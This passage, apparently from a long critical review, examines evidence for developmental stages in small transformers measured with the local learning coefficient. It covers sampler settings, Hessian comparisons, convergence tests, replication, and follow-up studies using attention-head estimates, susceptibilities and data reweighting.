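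Their table of possible substages labels the main boundary at step 320,000 a "near plateau", like the four extra candidates. But the estimate falls before that step and rises after it, so a smooth curve must have a slope of exactly zero near that step. The label may be a slip. If it isn't, the five main stages don't follow from a single consistent threshold.

A proper sweep would take little compute because it could reuse the existing LLC estimates, with no new training or sampling. Researchers could run the procedure with many combinations of settings and report how often each boundary appears. They could also fix the settings on one run before applying them to the other four. Hoogland and colleagues don't say whether they used the same smoothing and tolerance for every seed. If they adjusted these settings for each seed, the agreement between runs would be weaker evidence that the same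 stages appear in each.

### Curvature and the loss

Hoogland and colleagues compared the regression transformer's LLC with the trace of the Hessian (the total curvature) and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the sharpest direction). They estimated the trace and the eigenvalue from a batch of 1,024 samples at points throughout the run.

| Steps | Estimated LLC | Trace and largest eigenvalue |
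|---|---|---|
| Early LR2 | Rises | Rise |
| About 20,000–40,000 | Rises | Fall |
| 40,000 to about 120,000 | Falls | Fall |
| After about 120,000, in LR3 and LR4 | Falls | Rise |

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian measures miss three of the four boundaries. In the first version of the paper, they counted two misses and described plateaus in both measures at around steps 20,000 and 120,000. The second plateau is only about one checkpoint away from the boundary at 126,000, since checkpoints in that part of the run are about 5,000 steps apart. They don't say how close a plateau has to be to count as a match, and the number of misses partly depends on this.

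They attribute the misses to a few very sharp directions that dominate both measures. Suppose a network has one direction with a curvature of 1,000 and 500 directions with a curvature of 1. The trace is 1,500 and the theoretical LLC is 250.5. If 100 of the 500 directions become flat, the LLC falls by 50, or about 20%, but the trace falls by less than 7%. If the sharp direction's curvature rises to 1,100 at the same time, the trace doesn't change.

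This explains how the LLC could detect changes that the Hessian measures miss, but the comparison doesn't show that the LLC's boundaries are correct, because there is no independent list of true boundaries to check them against. The two kinds of measure summarise different properties of the loss, so both could be accurate and still have turning points at different times. Calling the Hessian's result a failure assumes that the LLC's boundaries are correct, which the comparison would need to establish.

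The network's behaviour doesn't clearly favour either measure. The curvature starts to fall around step 20,000, close to step 23,000, when the additional benefit of later examples stops growing. The main LLC boundaries miss this change but include step 320,000, when the layer normalization weights stop collapsing. The first version's table of possible substages also places the end of the worsening on large inputs at that step, although the same paper's account of the tests dates that worsening to steps 75,000 to 130,000. To decide which measure works better, researchers would need to choose the changes that matter before looking at either curve.

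The loss does better than the Hessian on this run, since it clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000. Measuring it also takes no extra computation. For the regression transformer, the LLC therefore adds the boundaries at steps 126,000 and 320,000 to those visible in the loss. It adds more for the language model, whose boundaries are hard to see in the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues don't report a Hessian comparison for that model.

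### A second method that later versions dropped

The first version of the paper used another method to support the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues called it essential dynamics, a term from the study of how molecules move. Like the joint trajectory PCA that Carroll and colleagues later used, it follows a network's outputs instead of its weights:

1. Record the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at many checkpoints.
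2. Use PCA to reduce these outputs to a curve in three dimensions.
3. Plot the curve along each pair of dimensions and smooth it.
4. Look for steps where the curve turns sharply or moves as if it were circling a fixed point.
5. If this happens at the same step in every plot, record a "form" at that step.

The researchers treated a form near a stage boundary as further evidence for the boundary.

| Boundary | Nearby form | Difference |
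|---|---|---|
| 900 (language) | None | – |
| 6,500 (language) | 7,000 | 8% later |
| 8,500 (language) | None | – |
| 17,000 (language) | 17,700 | 4% later |
| 1,000 (regression) | 2,500 | 150% later |
| 40,000 (regression) | 34,500 | 14% earlier |
| 126,000 (regression) | 106,100 | 16% earlier |
| 320,000 (regression) | None | – |

The two matches in the language model are good. In the regression transformer, the form at step 2,500 is too late to strongly support a boundary at step 1,000, and the other two matches are only approximate. A fourth form, at step 168,900, falls well inside LR4, and Hoogland and colleagues took it as a sign that LR4 might contain a further substage. No form can count against the stages under this approach, because a form near a boundary is taken to support it and a form anywhere else is taken to suggest a new one.

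PCA can create misleading turns, as in the joint trajectory plots, but the turn near step 7,000 has some outside support. Hoogland and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues had already seen the same feature in transformers with up to 13 billion weights. This suggests that the turn isn't peculiar to one small model, although it doesn't show whether the LLC would level off there in larger models.

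Hoogland and colleagues later removed this material and developed it in the separate study by Carroll and colleagues, so its removal is not evidence that the method failed. But the final version no longer has a second general-purpose method to support the boundaries, and relies instead on measurements chosen for each task, such as the bigram score.

### The learning-rate schedule

The regression transformer's learning rate schedule could have influenced its stages. The learning rate peaks at step 250,000, during LR4. Nobody has reported testing the schedule's effect, so it is only a possible confound.

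Because of the learning rate schedule, some training steps can move the weights much further than others. LR1 and LR2 together account for less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, while LR4 accounts for about 61%, although it takes up only 39% of the steps. The weights can therefore move much further in LR4 than we would expect from its number of steps.

If batch noise simplifies the network while the learning rate is high, the network could become more complex as the rate falls, settling on parameter values that need to be more precise. The estimate would then fall during the middle of the run and rise near the end, as it does in LR4 and LR5. The rise comes 70,000 steps after the learning rate peaks, so if the schedule is responsible, the network must respond with a delay or only once the rate is low enough.

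The five seeds can't rule out that the learning rate schedule helped to set the boundaries, because all the regression runs have the same schedule. The seeds agree closely, as we would expect if the schedule had this effect. The language model had a constant learning rate, so its stages don't have this problem. It also has no long decline like the one in LR3 and LR4, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this comparison shows little.

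The most direct test would be to move the learning rate's peak, for example to step 100,000 or 400,000, and see whether the boundary at step 320,000 moves with it. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether the decline happens without a peak. Training a regression transformer takes 1 to 5 TPU hours and estimating its LLC takes up to 72 CPU hours, so both experiments are feasible.

### Revisions and replication

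The first version (February 2024) and the final version (August 2025) give the same end step for each of the ten stages, and the same changes in loss and estimated LLC. These numbers come from the same two runs, so the agreement isn't a replication. The main new evidence is the repeat runs for the language model, which had only one seed in the first version.

The claims became more cautious. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that in-context learning emerges in "discrete developmental stages", and conjectured that development would remain simple on a large scale even in much larger models. Later that year, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues from the same group also described the language model's stages as discrete in a workshop paper, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. The final version refers to "distinct periods of change" and calls the evidence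 for a link between degeneracy and development "suggestive". It does not claim that the same changes occur in all transformers.

The title changed in a similar way. In February 2025, it was *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. By August, "and" had replaced "Drives". The earlier title was a causal claim, and supporting it would require evidence that changing the degeneracy changes how the network develops. Hoogland and colleagues have no such evidence, so the later title fits their results better.

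Hoogland and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims but don't usually retrain the models, so we can't tell from publication whether another team would find the same stages.

The follow-up closest to the language-model experiment isn't independent either, because three of its five researchers also worked on the original study. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied versions of the LLC to separate parts of a two-layer attention-only transformer. Studies of sorting, modular addition and reinforcement learning test whether the LLC tracks development in other networks, but they can't confirm boundaries at steps 900 or 6,500 of a language model's training.

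An independent team could train the language model from the published settings, choose the smoothing and tolerance in advance, and report every boundary it finds. Training takes about 6 GPU hours per run, and the version of the LLC estimates that uses less compute adds about 2 TPU hours. This is little enough compute that the team could run dozens of seeds and also vary the vocabulary size, the learning rate and the number of layers, which the original repeats kept fixed.

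## How far can the sampled estimates be trusted?

The estimates are better evidence of how one network changes during training, under fixed sampler settings, than of its actual local learning coefficient. Even these changes need careful interpretation, because the estimate responds to the slope and curvature of the loss at each checkpoint. In some stages, it may add little information beyond the loss curve.

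### Checkpoints that are not minima

A checkpoint from the middle of training generally isn't at the local minimum that the theory requires, so the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. This lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

In a direction with slope g but almost no curvature, the sampler's average position shifts downhill by nβg/γ, which lowers the average loss by nβg²/γ and the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ. To add up all such directions, we replace g² with the squared length of the gradient. At the language model's settings, a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by 4.7. At the regression transformer's settings, a gradient of length 0.1 would lower it by 3.3, almost as much as the estimate rises during all of LR5. Measuring the gradient on a large sample at each checkpoint would show how much this shift lowers the actual estimates.

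Hoogland and colleagues reply that strong localization kept their estimates stable. They add that in earlier tests the estimator recovered known values at weights found by ordinary training, and those weights may not have been exact minima. They are still surprised that the method works far from any minimum, and speculate that the estimator measures the LLC of a different loss function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point.

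Showing that the estimates are stable is weaker evidence than showing that they are accurate. A larger γ reduces the error from the slope, but it also reduces the contributions that the estimate is supposed to measure.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) develop the idea of a different loss function. They break the probabilities of token sequences into patterns they call modes, using singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Leaving out the weakest modes gives an effective data distribution. A network that has learned only common bigrams could be close to a minimum of the loss for text with no other patterns, even though it is far from a minimum for real text.

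They prove that, under certain conditions, sampling with the real data and sampling with the effective data give nearly the same estimate. The conditions are demanding:

- The omitted modes must have little effect on the model's loss or its gradient anywhere the sampler goes.
- The curvature of the loss there must stay below γ/nβ.

The first condition is hardest to satisfy in the middle of a stage, when the model is learning new patterns and its gradient points towards them. The argument therefore applies better at plateaus than between them.

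The curvature condition is a problem for both large and small models. Chen and Murfet calculate that it requires curvatures below 30 at the settings used for a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. The only comparison they give is a trained image network with 270,000 weights, whose largest curvature was about 150. The limits for the two small transformers are much lower, 4.6 for the language model and 0.2 for the regression transformer.

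Even where the condition holds, the tether is stronger than the loss in every direction, so each quadratic direction contributes less than half its theoretical value. The theorem can show that two estimates agree, but not that either equals an LLC. Chen and Murfet write that they don't completely resolve the question of minima.

### What localization does to a quadratic direction

Suppose the loss rises as ½hx² in one direction, where x is the distance from the checkpoint and h is the curvature. The sampler's target density in that direction is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²). This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the loss rises on average by ½h times that variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

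nβh / (2(nβh + γ))

How close this comes to the theoretical ½ depends on the size of h relative to γ/nβ. The value of γ/nβ is 100/21.7 (about 4.6) for the language model and 13.3/66.7 (about 0.2) for the regression transformer.

| Curvature h | Contribution, language model | Contribution, regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
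| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Directions with a curvature of 0.1 add almost nothing to the language model's estimate, but they add a third of their theoretical value to the regression transformer's. An estimate of 100 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for the two models.

When all curvatures are far below γ/(nβ), the formula simplifies to nβh/(2γ) for each direction, so the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. At the language model's settings, a trace of about 920 spread thinly over its 3.4 million weights would give an estimate of 100.

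Two experiments suggest that the estimate doesn't always just follow the trace. In the regression transformer, the trace began to rise around step 120,000 while the estimate kept falling. Cullen and colleagues found that the two moved together in their modular addition network until it had learned to generalise, after which the estimate kept falling while the trace rose. They attribute this to the network getting simpler overall while its remaining directions become sharper. There is no such comparison for the language model, where the larger γ/nβ makes the estimate more likely to follow the trace.

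There is also no natural point at which to stop lowering γ. If a network's curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold cut in γ would raise the estimate by the same amount, until γ/nβ fell below the smallest curvatures.

Both values of γ/nβ may be half as large as stated, because the γ/2 in the printed update rule may not be a misprint. The same factor appears in Hoogland and colleagues' tuning guide and in Carroll and colleagues' version of the rule, and halving the pull towards the checkpoint could still give stable estimates. If the code also uses γ/2, the values are about 2.3 for the language model and 0.1 for the regression transformer.

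### How local is the sampling?

In the theory, the best inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. For the regression transformer's sampling dataset of about a million sequences, nβ would then be about 76,000, but Hoogland and colleagues used 66.7. They explain that a large nβ requires very small steps, which require bigger batches and longer chains. They therefore replaced n with the batch size m, setting nβ to m/log m. For the language model's batches of 100 sequences, this gives 21.7, the value they used. For the regression transformer's batches of 1,024, it would give 148, so 66.7 must have come from tuning.

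A small nβ lets the sampler reach weights with a much higher loss than the checkpoint's. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so with the language model's nβ of 21.7, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 4.6 nats above the checkpoint's. If the checkpoint had a loss of 4, the average sampled loss would be 8.6, slightly worse than the loss of 8.5 from giving all 5,000 tokens equal probability. The axis of the published curves is marked from 75 to 150, which corresponds to rises of 3.5 to 6.9 nats. These figures are calculated from the published settings and would change if the code scaled the loss differently.

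The size of the noise makes such a large rise plausible. In nearly flat directions, the tether lets each of the language model's weights vary with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.1. Over the 256 coordinates of a position vector, this gives a random vector of length 1.6. The position vectors start training with lengths of about 0.7 to 0.9, so at first the noise is larger than the vectors. By step 6,400, some of them have grown to a length of about 6, and the noise would distort them much less.

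We can also calculate from the published results how the average sampled loss changed over each stage. This average equals the checkpoint's loss plus the estimate divided by nβ, so its change is the sum of the other two changes in this table.

| Stage | Change in checkpoint loss | Change in estimate, divided by nβ | Implied change in sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | +1.22 | −1.11 |
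| LM2 | −1.22 | +1.04 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | −0.32 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +2.23 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

In the regression transformer, the sampled loss was almost the same at the start of LR1, the end of LR1 and the end of LR2. The estimate rose by 170 over this period, nearly all because the checkpoint's own loss fell. The simplest explanation is that the noise destroys most of what the network has learned, so the sampled networks perform equally badly however well the checkpoint performs. The estimate would then be nβ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss, and in the first two stages it would add no information to the loss curve.

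The agreement is partly luck, since sampling noise alone could shift each sampled loss by about 0.06. The table also compares only the ends of stages. A plot of the sampled loss, which the estimator has to calculate anyway, would show whether it stays constant in between.

Over LR3 and LR4, the sampled loss fell by almost 1 while the checkpoint's loss fell by only 0.12, so the network became much less sensitive to noise without becoming much more accurate. The loss curve can't show this, so the stages where the regression transformer's estimate falls are better evidence for the method than the stages where it rises.

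The pattern is less regular in the language model. In LM4, as in LR1 and LR2, the rise in the estimate matches the fall in the checkpoint's loss. In LM1, the sampled loss also fell by more than 1 nat, so the sampled networks kept some of what the model had learned. The fall in the estimate during LM3 depends on a difference of only 0.07 nats between small declines in the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss.

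### Failed chains and sampling noise

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways the sampler can fail:

- If the gradient term is too large, the weights overshoot and the estimate explodes.
- If the step size is too small, the estimate is still moving when the chain ends.
- If γ is too small, the chain escapes to a region with lower loss and the estimate becomes negative.

In the first failure, the chain diverges along a quadratic direction whose curvature h is so high that (nβh + γ) exceeds 4 divided by the step size. The limit on h is about 180 for the language model and 200 for the regression transformer, not far above the curvature of 150 measured in the image network. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues checked theirs on some earlier checkpoints.

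The tuning is a search for settings at which these failures don't occur. It can't show that a stable estimate is correct, because the transformers' true local learning coefficients are unknown.

The language model's chains run for only 200 steps each, compared with 5,000 for the regression transformer. That is probably long enough for the tether to take effect, because the influence of the starting point fades in about 20 steps in flat directions at these settings. But each chain starts at the checkpoint, and the published settings list no burn-in (early steps that are discarded). According to the quadratic calculation, including the early steps lowers the estimate by about 5% in flat directions. This would affect all checkpoints in much the same way, so it would have little effect on the shape of the curve.

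The published curves look smoother than independent estimates would. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the sampler uses the same batches and noise every time. This is a sensible way to compare checkpoints, because an unusual batch affects them all similarly. When they used different seeds, the regression curve was noisier but had the same overall shape, and the difference was noticeable only towards the end of training. A smooth curve can still be wrong, because an error caused by one noise sequence would repeat from checkpoint to checkpoint.

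The regression transformer's estimates have a standard deviation of 4.2 across sampler seeds. If the noise at two checkpoints were independent, the difference between their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.9. The estimate falls by far more than that in LR4 and by about twice that in LR3, but rises by less than that in LR5. Reusing the seed should reduce the noise in these differences, but Hoogland and colleagues do not quantify the reduction.

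The small rise in LR5 may also come partly from the choice of loss. At eight checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues compared estimates from the training loss, which averages over overlapping parts of each sequence, with estimates from a version based on independent observations. The order of the estimates was the same, and the values were nearly identical except at the final checkpoint, where LR5 ends. There, the training loss gave a higher estimate.

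Other choices mattered less. Once the sampling dataset was large enough, making it larger hardly changed the estimates, and the batch sizes tested all gave similar results.

### The failed convergence tests

Carroll and colleagues checked their chains more formally with the Geweke test, which discards the burn-in and then compares the average over the first tenth of the chain with the average over the last half. The result should lie between −2 and 2 if the chain has settled. For most of their chains, it was well outside this range.

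They dropped the test because they judged it too sensitive. When the sampled losses are tightly clustered, even a tiny drift gives a large test value. They instead calculated the same difference as a percentage of the chain's average. This percentage was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were mostly chains that also looked unsettled on visual inspection, including those from the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks.

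This is a reasonable defence, since a drift can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. But the percentage appears to be relative to the whole sampled loss, while the estimate depends only on how far that loss rises above the checkpoint's loss. The drift is therefore a larger fraction of the estimate than that percentage.

The settings also make some drift inevitable. Carroll and colleagues used a tether of strength γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005. In a flat direction, the tether would need millions of steps to take effect, but their chains had only 4,000. The weights therefore wander in such directions until the chain stops, so the length of the chain, rather than γ, keeps the sampling local. By the quadratic calculation, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.14 to contribute half its theoretical value. If γ/nβ alone set that threshold, it would be 0.0003.

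They partly guarded against this problem by choosing a step size from a range in which the estimate hardly changed. Smaller steps cover less distance, so a stable estimate across that range suggests that the directions in which the chains wander contribute little to it. However, they ran this check on a small subset of their runs and checkpoints, and it can't make the estimates reliable for the low-task checkpoints whose chains were visibly still moving.

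### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks provide a more direct test because their exact learning coefficients are known. In their early tests, Lau and colleagues compared estimates at randomly generated weights with the lowest LLC possible for the network. The true value at those weights could be higher than this minimum, so an estimate could match the minimum and still be too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by building networks whose exact LLC they knew at the chosen weights. They started with matrices of zeros and ones, for which the LLC can be calculated, and then applied changes of basis that alter the weights but not the LLC. They tested highly degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also tested more typical solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the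 exact calculation quickly requires too much computation.

In a comparison of five samplers over a range of step sizes, each could give the right value on average at some step size. However, a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at highly degenerate ones.

The most effective sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which tracks the recent size of each weight's gradient and takes smaller steps where gradients are large. This lets one step size suit directions with very different curvatures. The method was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and its estimates varied less, although they were systematically too high at typical solutions. A version based on Adam did about as well, but its estimates deteriorated gradually when the step size was too large,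 while RMSProp's failed conspicuously, making a bad step size easier to notice when the true value is unknown.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on single attention heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile. There the RMSProp version, unlike plain SGLD, gave consistent estimates over training. They warn that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign that they are wrong.

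This matters for the stages because Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD on a similar, smaller language model. Their curves may still be right, since estimates for one attention head may behave differently from estimates for a whole network, and the five repeat runs produced similar curves. Re-estimating the curves from the saved checkpoints with the RMSProp sampler would be a simple check.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, whose first author also led the benchmark study, cites these tests as validating localized sampling. The tests validate it only for deep linear networks at exact minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that such networks don't show every kind of degeneracy found in other models. The tests also don't cover checkpoints from the middle of training.

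There is little further theoretical support for the estimates. Proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is at least 2. It is an open problem why local sampling nevertheless works so well in these networks.

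### Is the order of estimates reliable?

Researchers often defend the estimates by saying that their order is reliable even if their values aren't. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this by counting how many pairs of estimates were in the same order as the true LLCs. The adaptive samplers ordered more pairs correctly than plain SGLD and remained accurate at ordering them over more step sizes.

The benchmark is an easier task than identifying the stages. In the smallest class of networks with highly degenerate solutions, widths ranged from 50 to 500, so the true LLCs could differ about a hundredfold. The stage boundaries depend on much smaller differences; in LM3, for example, an estimate of around 100 falls by 1.57. The benchmark also compares separate networks rather than successive checkpoints of the same one.

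Even without sampling noise, the estimates can rank checkpoints in the wrong order if curvature changes between them. For example, if one checkpoint has 100 quadratic directions with a curvature of 0.1 and a later one has 60 with a curvature of 10, the estimate can rise even though the true coefficient falls.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical LLC | 50 | 30 |
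| Estimate at the language model's settings | 1 | 21 |
| Estimate at the regression transformer's settings | 17 | 29 |

Both estimates rise even though the theoretical LLC falls by 20. The example is extreme, but the regression transformer's curvature did change during training. Keeping the sampler settings fixed doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from the network's changing curvature.

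Plain SGLD could also distort a curve, because its error varies between solutions. If its estimates are accurate at typical solutions but too low at highly degenerate ones, a network that becomes more degenerate will appear to simplify more than it does. The direction of a large change such as LR4's would probably still be right, but its size might not be.

A more demanding check would be to re-estimate the whole curve at several values of γ and nβ. Chen and Murfet expect nβ to control the resolution of the estimate, with higher values letting rarer patterns, such as uncommon bigrams, affect it. They note that studies of transformers have hardly examined the effect of nβ beyond finding a value that works. If a boundary stayed at the same step across a wide range of settings, it would be unlikely to come from the sampler. If it moved, it might still mark a real change, but its position would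 depend on how finely the sampler resolves the loss.

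## Do other measurements and interventions support the stages?

Later studies of the language model support the order of changes from LM1 to LM4 but agree less on where the stages begin and end. In some new training runs, the fall in the estimated LLC that defines LM3 never occurs. Changing the training data can prevent induction heads or make them form sooner, but nobody has shown that a change in degeneracy causes a stage.

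Each of the four studies behind these findings shares at least one author with the original work, and three use the same 3-million-weight model. The LLC estimates for single attention heads, the susceptibilities and the influence measurements also rely on the original's sampler or a variant of it, so they share its faults. Attention scores, K-composition scores, ablations and the Hessian don't depend on sampled weights.

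### The whole-model curve again

Wang and colleagues re-estimated the original model's LLC curve on many kinds of text, with the sampler's nβ raised from about 22 to 30 and its γ from 100 to 200. On some datasets, the fall during LM3 moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to about 5,500–8,000. On others, including children's stories and computer code, it flattened out. They think the higher nβ is a more likely cause than the choice of text. If so, a modest change to the sampler can move a boundary by half the length of LM3, or remove the fall.

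They also trained three more models in the same way as the original and report that some runs have no LM3, but Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs. Nobody has explained the conflict. The sampler settings could be responsible, since the original fall in the estimated coefficient was so small, but the runs may also differ.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the trace of the language model's Hessian, which doesn't require the sampler, by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s. The trace shows transitions at about steps 900 and 8,500, but not at 6,500, and it keeps rising after LM4 while the LLC estimate mostly levels off. The trace uses the curvature at one point and the LLC estimate uses the loss at many nearby points, so they are unlikely to have the same errors. The trace therefore supports the two boundaries that appear in both measurements.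 The difference in LM5 suggests that the LLC estimate doesn't just measure the same thing as the trace.

In the same analysis, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training, but with these settings the sampler becomes unstable in a quadratic direction with curvature above about 130. The sampler probably didn't explore the sharpest directions properly, which is a reason for caution about its estimates.

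### Estimates for single attention heads

To estimate the LLC of one head, Wang and colleagues varied only that head's weights during sampling and held all the others at their checkpoint values. The LLC curves for the 16 heads start out similar and then diverge. The researchers had already classified the heads by their attention patterns and by ablation, without using the LLC. In layer 2, four clustering methods all separated the two induction heads from the other six. A method that picked two heads at random would choose this pair one time in 28, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

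The groups in layer 1 are less clear. With two clusters, the current-token head and the previous-token heads fell into the same group as head 1:1, which mostly predicts common sequences. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. Clusters fitted to the original run mostly carried over to the new runs, although the current-token head didn't stand out in one of them.

The single-head curves also show that LM4 contains more than one event. When Wang and colleagues estimated the curves on computer code, the one for induction head 2:8 turned several thousand steps before the one for 2:7. They checked this with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the dataset. Ablating one induction head leaves the other's contribution to the in-context learning score visible, and 2:8's contribution appeared before 2:7's. The whole-model curve combines both changes into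 one stage. Two of the four runs formed only one induction head, so this part of LM4 varies with the seed.

### A second circuit in LM3 and LM4

Most of the model's heads aren't part of the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues call these multigram heads because they mainly help predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. Examples include "keep … safe" and a closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one. This finding broadens the account of stage LM2, for which Hoogland and colleagues measured only sequences of adjacent tokens.

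To see when the model moves beyond simple sequences, Wang and colleagues repeated the estimates for each head with the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer in place of the actual next tokens. The new estimates stayed close to the ordinary ones early in training and began to diverge around LM3. They interpret the divergence as a relative loss of information about sequences that a one-layer model can predict.

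The sampler could produce a similar divergence by itself. Once the two-layer model surpasses the one-layer model, its weights are no longer near a minimum for the one-layer model's predictions, which lowers the estimate. The divergence would still show that the two models predicted differently, but not that particular heads had forgotten anything.

Three further checks, none of which uses the sampler, support a more specific account. In this account, the multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences separately until about the end of LM3. The first-layer heads then forget some of these sequences and start to support the second layer, which learns harder patterns such as nested brackets.

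- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** Wang and colleagues ablated each head and listed the 1,000 tokens whose predictions suffered most, out of 100,000 text samples. At step 8,500, head 1:8 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, it mainly affected brackets and similar patterns. Predicting "ago" after a length of time had moved from head 1:1 to head 2:1.
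- **Path patching.** They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded what the bracket-matching head 2:6 then produced, and inserted only that output into a normal run. This isolates what 2:6 receives from those heads. On nested brackets, the loss began to rise at the time the account predicts. On unnested brackets, there was some effect during LM4 but little by the end of training.
- **K-composition.** The connections between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads weakened during LM2 and strengthened together during LM4.

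At least two changes therefore occur near the boundary at step 8,500, the start of prefix matching and the start of this second circuit. The account may also explain why some runs lack LM3. In every run, the LLC estimates for the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, even when the whole-model estimate did not. If other parts of the network grew more complex at the same time, they could hide this fall in the whole-model estimate.

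Ablations also qualify the description of LM3 as the stage in which previous-token heads develop. Heads 1:2 and 1:5 attend more to the previous token during LM3, but the rise in loss from ablating them stands out only in LM4. They seem to acquire their attention pattern before the model depends on it much.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how an attention head's LLC estimate would change if a particular next token became slightly more common in a particular context. Researchers sample variations of that head's weights and calculate the susceptibility as the negative covariance between the rise in overall loss and the token's loss relative to the average. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

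The model has 16 heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. *Embryology of a Language Model* plots these lists in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. At the end of LM1, different kinds of token are mixed together. By the end of LM3, a group of spacing tokens has separated from the rest. During LM4, tokens that repeat an earlier pair also move away from the others. The share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component grows from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500.

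These plots can't be used to test the boundaries because their checkpoints were chosen to match the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. The study's plots of average susceptibility over training are more useful. For spacing tokens, the average starts to fall around step 1,000, close to the end of LM1. For repeated pairs, it starts to rise slowly around step 2,000, well inside LM2, then rises faster from some time before step 10,000. The faster rise begins roughly at the start of LM4, but there is no boundary near the start of the slow rise.

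The spacing tokens are the main discovery that the single LLC curve did not show. The spacing tokens that separate from the other tokens follow a run of other spaces, and by the end of training they are ordered in the plot by the length of that run. This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, although nobody has worked out how. One end of the group rejoins the other tokens by step 17,500, but the other end does so only during LM5, a stage that Hoogland and colleagues could not link to any change. UMAP can distort distances, so the rejoining is weaker evidence than the separation, which persisted when the researchers changed UMAP's main setting. The results were broadly similar across all four seeds.

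### Influence over training

The influence of one training example on another also changes as induction heads form. Lee and colleagues measure this influence by how strongly the losses on two tokens vary together across sampled weights. They trained a 14-million-weight Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. Their test sequences consisted of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and no two sequences shared a token. The influence between the repeated parts of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the influence between other parts hardly changed. Induction scores, which are computed without sampling weights, began to rise just before the influence between repeated parts did.

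This supports the prediction that influence changes when a network acquires a new ability. It doesn't test the stage boundaries, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare the timing of these changes with plateaus in an LLC curve. They did use the more reliable RMSProp version of the sampler.

They then tested whether the timing of the data matters. They trained copies of a 3-million-weight transformer from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each copy, they multiplied the loss on repeated pairs by four during a single 500-step window.

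| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or disrupted |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

Without extra weight, the heads formed at about step 7,000. With extra weight in late windows, they formed as early as step 5,000. The same kind of data can therefore help or hinder their formation, depending on when the model receives it. The effect switched from hindering to helping at about the time the losses on repeated pairs began to vary together more strongly in the unmodified model.

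Each window had only one run, and no run gave extra weight to other tokens. Some of the early disruption could therefore come from distorting the loss at a sensitive point in training, regardless of which tokens got extra weight. If the original model's stages applied to this one, the change of direction would fall inside LM2, far from any boundary.

### Reweighting the data throughout training

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose training data that should produce a desired change inside a network. For small changes, they write

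dμ = χ · dh

where dh lists the changes in how much each training token counts, dμ lists the resulting changes in the heads, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. To find the data for a desired dμ, they invert χ and take the smallest solution. If the target is one principal component of the heads' responses, the solution is to reweight tokens according to their position along it. They chose the second component, which separates repeated pairs from other tokens.

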